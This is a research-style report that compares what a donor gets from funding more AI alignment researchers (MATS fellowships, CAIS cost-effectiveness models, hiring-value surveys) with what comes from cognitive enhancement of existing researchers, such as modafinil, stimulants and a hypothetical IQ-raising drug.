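# Cognitive Enhancement or More Researchers: Comparing the Cost of Additional Alignment Research

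## What is being compared, and in what unit

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Some researchers study what the internal components of trained models compute, which is called interpretability. Others build tests for dangerous abilities or try to make models misbehave before release. A few work on mathematical theories of what an agent is. Headcounts rarely separate alignment research from other technical AI safety research, so this report uses "alignment research" to mean all of it.

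Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay for part of this work through their own safety teams. The British government runs an AI Security Institute, and universities support professors and their doctoral students. Most independent laboratories are nonprofits funded by donations, and the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money.

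A donor who wants more alignment research can try to expand the field by adding researchers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists fellowships, career guidance, events where newcomers meet established researchers, and university groups as the usual means. A typical purchase would be $50,000 of stipends for undergraduates with places on a machine-learning safety project.

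Alternatively, the donor can try to make existing researchers more productive through cognitive enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's mental performance above its usual level with drugs, supplements, brain stimulation or training. A typical purchase would be a year's supply of modafinil, a wakefulness drug prescribed for narcolepsy, for someone who already has a desk, a salary and a project. Some people would go further and fund the development of much stronger enhancement than anyone can buy today, a bet on future technology with a different cost structure. The donor therefore has three options: expand the field, enhance its members with what is available, or develop something much more powerful.

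### How many researchers there are

The size of the field limits how much enhancing existing researchers can achieve. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work (two half-time people count as one), compared with McAleese's estimate of about 300 for 2022. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives the 2022 figure some support. It estimates that the whole field, including policy, had around 400 people, three quarters of them in technical research. However, Hilton's 90% interval ran from 200 to 1,000, so the support is weaker than the close match suggests.

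McAleese listed 70 organisations, 67 of them still active. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and the people behind its publications, then settled on a headcount he describes as "an intuitive guess". For the large companies, he used research agendas and published output to estimate 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's team already had more than 40.

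The count leaves out people who work on safety for part of their time, and McAleese grants that the big companies could have many of them. It also misses researchers whose employers he did not think to list. Another commenter noticed that the new data had also raised the figures for past years, with the 2016 estimate going from under 50 researchers to over 100. If each revision turns up people who had been in the field for years, the commenter reasoned, the true number today is probably 50 to 100% higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese's reply explains part of the increase. He had added organisations, but he had also switched to a cruder model that credits every organisation with its present staff from the year of its founding, so DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. Inflating the early years also flattens the curve, which makes his fitted growth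 rate of 21% a year hard to trust.

No one appears to have published a count of the whole field for 2026. The closest is an estimate for four companies in Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which gives 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The laboratories declined to give staff numbers, so Olson got the estimate from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low but did not give their own figures.

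Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic where McAleese has 40, but it counted much more broadly, so the difference should not be read as growth since 2025. Glass.ai included people who keep the products secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and even participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). McAleese tried to include only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Six hundred is a usable round number for the technical field, though probably a low one.

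### Output per dollar

The quantity to compare is the expected counterfactual gain divided by the cost:

yield = (expected output with the payment − expected output without it) ÷ cost

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of ten extra years of research counts as one year. "Counterfactual" means that only the difference made by the payment counts, and ignoring this can change the answer several times over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fellowship place costs $50,000 and 40% of fellows go on to do a year of alignment research of average quality, but 30% would have done so anyway. The gain is 0.1 years of research per place, or 2 years per million dollars, compared with 8 years per million if all 40% were counted. The same correction applies to enhancement, since paying for a drug that a researcher was already buying adds no research.

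An option can have a high yield per dollar and still deliver a small total gain. Suppose a drug costs $1,000 a year and raises a researcher's expected output by 1%, again an invented figure. Its yield is 10 years of research per million dollars, five times that of the fellowship. But there are only about 600 people to give it to. Giving it to all of them costs $600,000 a year and adds 6 years of research annually, and spending more on it adds nothing. The fellowship could in principle absorb $50 million and return 100 years of research, if its yield held up at that scale. So a donor with half a million dollars and a donor with fifty million could agree on every number and still put most of their money into different options.

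Marginal figures are the ones to use when deciding on the next grant. Whether a yield holds up at scale depends on the marginal researcher, the next person who would enter the field if slightly more money were spent. That person may be better or worse than the average researcher already in it. Marginal cost can also differ from average cost. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that built a cost-effectiveness model for programmes of this kind, budgets $350,000 for a student group at a top university, of which $68,000 is fixed regardless of the number of students. Expanding such a group by a tenth would therefore cost about $28,000, rather than the $35,000 that the average cost implies, assuming that each new student adds the same variable cost as the existing ones.

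Later costs are also easy to miss. A stipend is paid once, but a recruit who stays in the field needs a salary every year afterwards. CAIS puts the cost of funding a talented research scientist for one year at $500,000, but it divides a programme's benefit by the programme's own budget, which leaves out later salaries. This is reasonable if the salaries come from money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated. It is much less reasonable if they come from grants by the same few foundations, which would then have less to spend on other alignment research.

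Enhancement also mixes one-time and recurring costs. A drug costs money every year and can be expected to help only while the person takes it. A course of cognitive training costs money once, and its effect may fade. Developing a much stronger method would take a large sum before anyone benefited, then a further sum for each user. A fair comparison has to count costs and gains over the same period.

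### Effect sizes

Trials of cognitive enhancement measure scores on tests of memory, attention or reasoning, and seldom measure research itself. They usually report the result as an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between the average scores of treated and untreated people divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average).

If the untreated group averages 100 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15, and the treated group averages 103, then *d* = 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person does better than about 58% of the untreated group, and a randomly chosen treated person outscores a randomly chosen untreated person about 56% of the time. On a test with a standard deviation of 5, the same three-point difference would give *d* = 0.6.

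In the example, an effect size of 0.2 corresponds to a 3% rise in the score, not 20%, and even the 3% depends on the test designers' arbitrary choice of zero. Converting *d* to research output requires two numbers that the trial doesn't provide: how far the improvement extends to tasks unlike those trained or tested, which psychologists call far transfer, and how much research output changes with the abilities in question.

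### Researcher-years and QARYs

The simplest unit of output is the researcher-year, which is what one average current alignment researcher produces in one year. A field of 600 full-time researchers produces 600 researcher-years annually, and a drug that raised everyone's output by 1% would add 6. The comparison can then be expressed as a break-even gain, which is the percentage by which enhancement must raise a researcher's output to yield as much per dollar as recruitment.

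Research output may well follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total, so the average researcher may not be typical. If nine of ten researchers produce 0.5 units each and the other produces 5.5, the average is 1, but nobody is near it. A recruit who resembles the typical member adds only half a researcher-year, slightly less than the 0.55 researcher-years gained by raising the top researcher's output by 10%.

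CAIS uses a more elaborate unit, the quality-adjusted research year or QARY. One QARY is a year of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers, who works at peak productivity, in the present, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Anything that departs from this standard gets a heavier or lighter weight:

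| Factor | Where it equals 1 | Examples of other values |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | A full year of research | Less for part-time work |
| Role | Research scientist | Professor 10; engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine-learning researcher | 10 for an unusually productive scientist |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model); 0 for topics with little bearing on safety |
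| Productivity | The researcher's peak | Lower early in a career |
| Time discount | Research done today | 0.8 for research a year from now |
| Chance of staying | Certain to remain in AI | Falls as the years pass |

The model multiplies these factors at each moment and adds up the result over 60 years. Role and ability stay constant, so they can stand outside the integral:

QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying) dt

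To evaluate a programme, CAIS works this out with and without the programme, multiplies the difference by the number of participants, and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

In CAIS's introductory example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so each gets a role weight of 0.02. They would work from year 2 to year 60, on adversarial robustness (relevance 1) with the programme and on something irrelevant to safety (relevance 0) without it. If every other factor is 1, each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme yields 11.6 QARYs in total, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

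That example leaves out the time discount. In the full model, CAIS counts research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, reasoning that early work does more to shape a young and growing field. With the discount, the 58 years of work in the example count as about 2.9, so the score falls from 58 to just under 3. A donor who thinks the best safety work will have to wait for more advanced models could reject the discount and get a score twenty times higher for the same programme. The other weights are also open to dispute, since they come from surveys of practitioners and the judgement of CAIS staff.

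QARYs and researcher-years are different units, though both sound like one person working for one year. The QARY is based on an average machine-learning researcher working on adversarial robustness, while the researcher-year is based on the people now in alignment. In CAIS's model, a year of work by a scientist with ability 10 on a topic with relevance 10 comes to 84 QARYs. Comparing that figure directly with a drug's gain of 0.05 researcher-years would give a result that is off by a large factor. To convert between the units, one has to decide where the average alignment researcher stands on CAIS's scales. With ability 1, a researcher-year at peak productivity is worth 10 QARYs if relevance is 10 and 100 QARYs if relevance is 100, and no measurement settles which relevance is right.

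Enhancement would fit into the QARY formula, since a treatment that raised output by 5% would multiply the productivity factor by 1.05 for as long as it worked. But CAIS modelled only courses, fellowships, student groups, stipends, prizes and conference events, and no one appears to have published an estimate, in QARYs or any other unit, that compares recruitment with enhancement. Anyone who wants the comparison has to assemble it from separate literatures, and only the recruitment literature already has results expressed as research per dollar.

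## The case for recruiting and training more researchers

Supporters of expanding the field point to existing training programmes for alignment researchers. The organisers know what one more place costs and can check a year later whether the person who took it is still in the field. A donor who prefers cognitive enhancement has to guess at most of the equivalent costs and results.

They also argue that a training programme can keep growing for as long as it finds good applicants and people willing to supervise them, whereas a drug can help only the researchers already in the field. Some of the people the programme adds will stay for decades, and a few will found organisations or train others.

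MATS, a mentored research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, calls reducing AI risk "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". A field is talent-constrained when it has money to spend but too few people who could use it well. If that is true of alignment, another grant to an established group would achieve little, and donors should fund the recruitment and training of new researchers instead.

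Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, adds an argument based on uncertainty. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he compares MATS to an index fund. Experts disagree about when very capable AI will arrive and which research will matter when it does, so MATS spreads its fellows over many research agendas, including a few long shots. New people can take up questions that nobody is working on, while enhancement would probably do more to speed up projects existing researchers have already chosen.

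### What a fellow costs

MATS places each fellow with an established researcher for about three months. While raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The stipend and the budget for compute (computing time for experiments) account for much of that, and both have changed from cohort to cohort:

| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute | Approximate total |
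|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | $30,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | up to $16,000 a month | up to $62,000 |

Housing, meals, travel and staff are extra costs, and Kidd's figure of $40,800 would leave about $14,000 for them in summer 2026. In MATS's winter 2027 cohort, a technical fellow who used the whole compute budget would cost 50% more than Kidd's figure before housing and meals, so that figure is probably already too low for that kind of fellow.

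It also excludes the funded extension of 6 to 12 months that about 75% of fellows continue into, according to MATS. At the winter 2027 rate of $7,680 a month, the extension costs between $46,000 and $92,000 in stipend alone. Someone who completes both stages therefore costs roughly $87,000 to $133,000, plus compute for the extension.

After the training, someone has to pay the researcher's salary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training costs $100,000 and the graduate works for five years at a nonprofit that spends $200,000 a year on each researcher. If we count only the training, the donor gets 5 years of research for $100,000, or 50 years per million dollars. If we also count the salary, those 5 years cost $1.1 million, which is about 4.5 years per million. Including the salary lowers the estimate by a factor of eleven, a bigger change than most disagreements over the quality of the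 training could make.

Which way is right depends again on whether the foundations that paid for the training also pay the salary. They often do if the graduate joins a nonprofit, but not if the graduate joins Anthropic.

Supporters have a good record to show that spending can grow. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. It has moved from two cohorts a year to three, and if each matched the summer's size, it would train about 360 people a year for about $15 million at Kidd's price per person. Mentors may run short before applicants do. Anthropic runs a similar programme, which has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it.

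### Where the alumni go

MATS counted 631 alumni when applications for winter 2027 opened. It says that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. It had 446 alumni at the beginning of 2026, so 75% is about 335 people. McAleese counted only 600 people in the whole technical field. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since MATS also trains people for policy work, but a large part of the present field has clearly passed through one programme.

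An outside count found a similar share. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that about 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He calls the result directional. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye whether each job counted as safety work. Some of the fellowships train journalists and policy staff, so 80% is not a retention rate for technical researchers.

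The profiles came from LinkedIn, which biases the sample. Clay thinks they cover a third to a half of all alumni, and he found 218 from MATS when MATS claimed 446. A commenter suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and removed the fellowship from their profiles because it means little to their new employers. Some might instead be senior safety researchers avoiding cold messages, though the commenter thought this less likely. Adding up the alumni of different programmes would also count some people more than once, because 21.5% of the people in Clay's data had done at least one other fellowship.

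MATS's own alumni survey has the same weakness to a greater degree. It drew 123 responses in 2025, and alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer. MATS acknowledges this and treats the results as evidence about the upper bound of its impact.

Alumni in the survey most often said they had gained better research or technical skill from the programme (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Skill makes someone a better researcher wherever they work, while a résumé and a reference help them get a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, a better résumé or reference changes who gets hired without adding researchers, though the programme may still improve the field by helping employers choose well.

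None of these figures measures how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, and there is reason to think many would have. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, and in practice applicants need some research to show. People who have already done safety research and win a place against that competition are the most likely to have found another way in.

The cost of each added researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered safety without MATS. If 75% of fellows end up in safety and 50% would have done so anyway, the programme adds a quarter of a researcher per fellow. At Kidd's cost per fellow, that is about $163,000 per added researcher. If 65% would have done so anyway, the figure rises to $408,000. The 50% and 65% shares are hypothetical, because no one seems to have measured the real one. Clay lists it as an open question that several fellowship leads want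 answered. MATS ranks its applicants, so it could start by tracking those who narrowly missed a place.

Founders may be an exception to this scepticism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in a testimonial that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is the person best placed to judge, although MATS chose the quotation for its fundraising. If even a few such claims are true, a handful of organisations could account for much of what the programme has achieved, and an average over fellows would not show this.

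Some recruits end up working on capabilities, which means helping to make AI systems more powerful. In reply to a commenter, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the alumni in his data, around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may not be doing capabilities research, and the estimate excludes alumni who do it at smaller companies.

By Clay's figures, about 18 alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If all of them owed their careers to the fellowships, the programmes would do net harm only if the average capabilities recruit did more than 18 times as much harm as the average safety recruit did good. The margin is thinner if most of the safety alumni would have entered the field anyway and the capabilities alumni would never have joined an AI company without a fellowship. The line between safety and capabilities work is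 also blurred, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The 4.5% figure isn't enough to reject the case for fellowships, but a donor who believes that faster AI progress is very dangerous should want a much better count.

### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

The only detailed estimates of the research that programmes like these produce per dollar come from models that CAIS published in 2023, which use the quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) described above. CAIS modelled three programmes for working researchers at or around NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference: a social, a workshop, and a prize for detecting trojans. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programmes for students, including a discontinued summer course and the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school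 students. For comparison, CAIS also estimated the return on paying a talented scientist or PhD student to work on trojans.

| Programme | Budget | QARYs per $1M before time adjustments | Final QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference social | $5,200 | 394,000 | 29,000 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Trojan-detection prize | $65,000 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
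| Scientist, one year | $500,000 | 200 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 200 | 35 |
| Undergraduate summer course | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 |

The time adjustments cover discounting, changes in productivity over a career and the chance of leaving AI research. (The two entries of 200 follow from CAIS's weights for ability, role and relevance; CAIS published the rest.)

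A conference social comes out 170 times as cost-effective as hiring a scientist, mostly because it costs far less per participant. CAIS estimates that cost at about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize, compared with $500,000 for the scientist. At $15 per person, almost any lasting effect on participants' work would make the social look cost-effective.

CAIS assumed that people who attend a social go on to do research that is very slightly more relevant to safety and stays that way, not that they become alignment researchers. A commenter who went through the published code found that the average attendee's relevance rose from about 0.206 to 0.257, where 1 is the relevance of adversarial robustness.

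With a discount of 20% a year, even an endless career is worth only 5 years of present research, so that gain of 0.05 adds at most 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 QARYs for each scientist who attends. A professor counts as ten scientists and adds up to 2.5 QARYs. If enough attendees are professors, the average reaches roughly half a QARY per attendee, and a few hundred attendees produce the 150 QARYs that CAIS attributes to the evening.

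The commenter found half a research year per guest surprising and wondered whether CAIS knew of some especially valuable collaboration that had begun there. According to the published method, the number came from asking practitioners what they believed about participants' research before and after the social. CAIS calls this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. Until someone does, the 29,000 figure rests mostly on a guess about the social's effect and on its very low cost. If the true effect were a hundredth of the assumed one, the social would still be more cost-effective than the scientist, but only by a factor of 1.7. If the effect were zero, the social would have added no research.

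Relevance weights affect results just as strongly elsewhere in the model. CAIS modeled a hypothetical prize for research on power aversion (keeping models from seeking power), giving the topic a relevance of 100, compared with 10 for trojans, and cutting the award money by $15,000. The score rose from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per million dollars. CAIS concedes that two plausible views about relevance could produce results that differ by three orders of magnitude.

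Discounting barely affects the order of the three conference programmes, since each loses about the same proportion of its score, but it greatly changes how students compare with direct funding. Before the time adjustments, the student group scored 14 times as high as the scientist, and undergraduate stipends scored three times as high as the prize. Afterwards, the student group scored slightly lower than the scientist, and the stipends slightly lower than the prize. A scientist who starts today loses almost nothing to the discount, while an undergraduate may need years of study before doing any research. A donor who rejects the discount would therefore rank the students first again.

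A second million dollars would probably buy less research than the first. The social costs only $5,200, and CAIS notes that socials scale much less well than workshops or prizes. By CAIS's own figures, the workshop has diminishing returns too. A version with $75,000 less in awards would cost $35,000 and yield 250 QARYs, or about 7,000 per million dollars. The full version yields 360, so the last $75,000 buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million, which is less than half the workshop's average in the table.

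Readers also doubted the direct-funding figures. One asked how paying a scientist for one year could produce more than 80 years of research. Another explained that the weights of 10 for ability and 10 for relevance multiply to 100, which slight losses for timing and productivity reduce to 84. A reply from CAIS's side confirmed this. For the PhD student, the reply gave a rough product of 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for role × 5 years × 0.5 for discounting, or 12.5, which more exact inputs reduce to between 8 and 9. A third reader looked for the tenfold ability in the code, found every ability parameter set to 1, and asked where the 10 came from.

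The replies explain the arithmetic but do not show that the weights are right. The tenfold ability also makes the programmes look worse by comparison, because CAIS gave the conference-goers only average ability. Leaving out later salaries makes the programmes look better. This omission matters little for professors, whose universities will pay them regardless of what they study, and most for undergraduates who will need jobs at nonprofits.

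An estimate for AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, shows how much such numbers depend on their assumptions. Its author began with a cost of $30,000 per new researcher and assumed that each would do ten years of research at full quality, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. Another commenter pointed out that CAIS values engineers at a tenth of scientists, and that at CAIS's discount rate even an infinite career adds up to only 5 discounted years. The author then counted ten years of work as 4.5, assumed that half of the recruits become scientists, ignored the engineers, and arrived at about 75. He added that a three-year delay before newcomers start work would halve this, bringing the total reduction to nearly nine tenths.

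The CAIS exercise supports a weaker claim than its table suggests. Reaching researchers who already have jobs costs so little that even a very small effect would justify it, but it is not known whether there is any effect. Only the student programmes train new researchers.

### What a new researcher is worth

One can also value an extra researcher by asking people in the field what they would pay for one, rather than by modelling a career. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare various goods with a basic unit. The unit was a programme like MATS graduating one extra technical researcher of typical quality. He kept 50 of the 61 responses and discarded the rest, mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension check.

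One of the goods was $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answers implied that this was worth eight graduates, or $125,000 per researcher, which Alexander rounded to $100,000. The answers ranged widely, and he recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

A member of MATS's staff replied that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which puts the cost then at $20,000 to $25,000. Taken at face value, this means that MATS was training researchers for at most a quarter of their value. With Kidd's later cost figure of $40,800, the ratio falls to about two and a half. For a fellow who also completes the extension, the cost is $87,000 to $133,000, about what Alexander's respondents thought a graduate was worth.

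Another commenter objected that Alexander had asked about a typical graduate, while extra money pays for the marginal one, who is presumably worse. Most fellows have also spent dozens or hundreds of hours on reading lists, courses and community events before they apply, and someone had to fund those.

The staff member agreed that the marginal fellow might be somewhat worse but did not think this mattered much. Mentors choose fellows by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people, so MATS does not work down a single ranking as its budget grows. An extra place often lets MATS support another mentor with different tastes. The staff had overestimated some fellows and underestimated others, even after reading their research plans. The cohort at the time was the largest so far and, according to its mentors, the most skilled.

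The critic replied that if additional fellows were as good as the others, MATS should replace its worst fellows with them. That seems logical, but it requires MATS to know who its worst fellows are. If selection is noisy, the person just below the line may be nearly as good as the person just above it, in which case a modest expansion would lower quality only slightly. The record cohort is weaker evidence, because the applicant pool may have improved at the same time. Expanding to several times the present size would be a much harder test of the staff member's view.

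Older surveys gave far higher estimates of what a hire is worth. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* reports a 2017 survey of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The organisations said how much in donations they would give up to keep a recent hire for three years. For junior staff, the median was $250,000, and about a third answered more than $500,000. Some answered over $10 million for a senior person.

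The 2018 survey produced similarly large numbers, which readers found hard to reconcile with how slowly the same organisations were hiring. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much*, 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that the respondents were wrong, because they answered from intuition in a couple of minutes. It also gives two reasons why a sincere answer might be high: an organisation that raises money easily places little value on another donation, and an existing employee has already been through an expensive hiring process, so keeping one is worth more than finding one.

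The same article gives an example in which supervising anybody uses up $100,000 of a manager's time each year. A recruit who produces $150,000 of value then adds a net $50,000, one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 adds nothing. The strongest recruit produces only 36% more than the middle one but is worth five times as much to the organisation. A new researcher who is a little below average could therefore be worth far less than average once supervisors' time is counted.

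A later survey asked narrower questions. For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 people at a gathering of effective altruist leaders estimated the value of hires to their own organisations:

| Comparison | Junior, average | Senior, average |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
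| A person of that calibre joining the community, over a lifetime | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The difference between the first two rows explains part of the disagreement about recruitment. If alignment organisations leave posts empty because they can't find good candidates, a new researcher's value is roughly that in the second row. If they can nearly always hire their second choice, it is roughly that in the first row, which is two thirds lower for junior researchers.

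The lifetime figures are hard to believe. In the senior column, a lifetime is worth 16 times the advantage of a first choice over a second, but few people hold 16 senior jobs in their lives. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents found these questions difficult and that their answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. The averages are also well above what a typical respondent said. Because the organisations work on many causes, none of these figures is a price for an alignment researcher specifically, and nobody appears to have published a newer survey that gives one. Alexander's $125,000, though flawed, remains the closest estimate.

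### Is talent still the constraint?

In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in AI safety and other existential risks agreed to publish their answers to a survey. According to the organisers, attendees broadly agreed that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety. MATS starts from nearly the same premise. But the claim comes from memos that attendees wrote for the event, not from a question that all of them answered.

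Survey respondents could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). Almost all of that lean came from people who expected human-level AI after 2032.

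The two results are compatible. Someone who thinks technical research has money but lacks people could well send the next dollar to policy. Someone else might think technical research now has enough of both, at least compared with neighbouring fields. The survey can't distinguish between these views, which have opposite implications for a donor considering funding a technical fellowship.

Critics also questioned the choice of attendees. One commenter, apparently familiar with the event, thought that the invitations favoured a single cluster of opinion, which he guessed might represent 30% of the thinking in the field, and that the reading list had pushed attendees towards some of the answers. The organiser agreed that the group was selected but thought the reading had influenced attendees less than the commenter suggested.

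"Talent" may also be too broad a term. By 2019, 80,000 Hours had decided that its talk of talent gaps had confused people, and that it was more useful to name the specific skills a given problem lacks. One respondent in 2026 did this, asking for programmes for experienced people who could start and lead organisations. The respondent described most existing fellowships as internship programmes for the AI companies, which was fine but not enough. According to Kidd's interview, safety organisations used to want, above all, people who could run and analyse experiments within an existing agenda, but that has begun to shift as the organisations grow and AI coding tools take over some of the engineering. Demand for that role may have changed by the time someone training for it today finishes the extension.

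If the shortage is of research leaders, three months of training won't produce many of them quickly, and the 360 fellows a year that MATS could train will increase the demand for existing leaders' time. A donor who accepts that diagnosis has a reason to consider whether anything could help those leaders get more done in the hours they have.

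## The case for enhancing existing researchers with available means

The argument for enhancement starts from the cost of an established researcher. If a nonprofit spends $200,000 a year on each researcher, the illustrative figure used above, one per cent of a researcher's annual output costs $2,000.

Some enhancers cost far less than that. The British health service has paid about 22 pence for a dose of modafinil, or roughly $105 a year for a daily user. Creatine, a supplement that athletes take to build muscle, costs $119 a year according to *Break-even analysis of creatine supplementation* (Grilo, 2024). A $105 drug would pay for itself if it raised the output of a $200,000 researcher by about 0.05%. If medical appointments added another $1,500 a year, which is a guess, the drug would need to raise output by 0.8%.

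The donor also avoids most of the work of recruitment, since nobody has to find the researcher, train them or take time from a manager to supervise them. The gain arrives sooner as well. If the field is short of research leaders, a drug could in principle increase a leader's output directly, whereas another cohort of fellows would increase the number of people waiting for a leader's time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), before alignment was a profession. He imagined an inexpensive and completely safe drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1%. The effect would be hardly noticeable in a single person, but if all of the world's 10 million scientists benefited, science would speed up about as much as if it had gained 100,000 new scientists. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *Cognitive Enhancement*, make a similar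 comparison between a cheap, safe pill and years of extra education.

The argument is somewhat weaker in a field of 600 people, where the same drug would add the equivalent of six researchers. The gain per pill is unchanged, but Bostrom was describing what the drug's inventor achieves, and the inventor's costs are spread over 10 million users. A donor who funds a trial or a clinic for alignment researchers has to justify the expense with a gain of six researcher-years a year. If nobody would notice the gain, as Bostrom remarks, a researcher also cannot find out whether a 1% enhancer works by trying it.

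### Longer hours and more stimulants

In *Consider working more hours and taking more stimulants*, a post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum, Arjun Panickssery addresses people who have never considered working 60 hours a week instead of 30 to 40. He thinks the best working week may be very long, since chief executives and other top performers often work long hours. He adds that extra hours compound early in a career, because someone who completes more projects learns faster. He also suspects that people overrate the risk of burnout. If most of a person's expected impact comes from a small chance of becoming an exceptional performer, he reasons, it makes sense to copy the habits of exceptional performers, even though many people who copied them failed.

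Panickssery discusses stimulants in an addendum, noting that famous intellectuals and artists often took them. In a large survey of people who use supposed cognitive enhancers, 12.5% credited Adderall, a brand of amphetamine, with a life-changing effect. He concludes that trying a stimulant could be very informative even if it probably won't change your life. But 12% said the same of weightlifting, so on his own evidence it could be nearly as likely to change a researcher's life. A commenter added that the respondents were self-selected and reported on themselves, that there was no control group, and that the post leaves out the survey's questions about side effects.

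Panickssery concedes that the experiment "might be less worthwhile" for intellectual research than for operations, entrepreneurship or community-building. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, whose limit for the harder kinds of writing and programming is about five hours a day. The philosopher Will MacAskill guesses that his first three hours supply two thirds of the value of an eight-hour day, which makes each later hour worth less than a third of an early one. He isn't convinced that a ninth and tenth hour add anything in the long term. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, says that the most people can gain by working harder is often around 25%. A gain that large would still be an enormous return on a cheap pill, but nobody in the post estimates how much of it a researcher would get from a stimulant.

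### What a hypothetical drug would be worth

A British junior doctor tried to estimate the cost of pharmacological enhancement in a cause profile on the EA Forum, an essay assessing whether a problem deserves more charitable money. The essay considers a future drug that raises IQ by 15 points and would cost $106 a year. That figure is the price of modafinil plus one dollar to cover a billion dollars of development costs spread over a billion users.

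The model adapts a method that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used for adding iodine to salt. Each IQ point raises wages by 1%, so 15 points raise them by 15%. An 80% chance that the drug works reduces this to 12%. Over a 35-year working life, discounted at 4% a year, the gains add up to 2.33 times one year's income on a logarithmic scale, which counts the same percentage rise equally for rich and poor. The doctor multiplies this by the 44% of the world's population in the labour force and by the 30% of those workers who would use the drug and benefit from it. After a further deduction for fading effects, $100,000 spent on the drug creates 334 units of value, against 344 for the same sum given in cash to poor households, a ratio of 0.97.

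| Assumption changed | Value relative to cash transfers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Cost of $10 a year instead of $106 | 10.30 |
| Wages rise by 30% instead of 15% | 2.06 |
| 70% of people benefit instead of 30% | 2.40 |

(Scaling 0.97 in proportion would give 1.94 and 2.27 in the last two rows, so those figures seem to start from a slightly different baseline.)

The 0.97 ratio is less reliable than the table suggests, because the model compares 35 years of benefits with one year's cost. That is reasonable for iodine, which can permanently benefit a developing brain, but someone who takes a daily pill has to keep buying it. Counting every year's cost lowers the ratio to 0.05. The model also has an error in the opposite direction, since it includes $106 for every person in the population though only 13% would use the drug. Correcting both errors gives a ratio of about 0.38.

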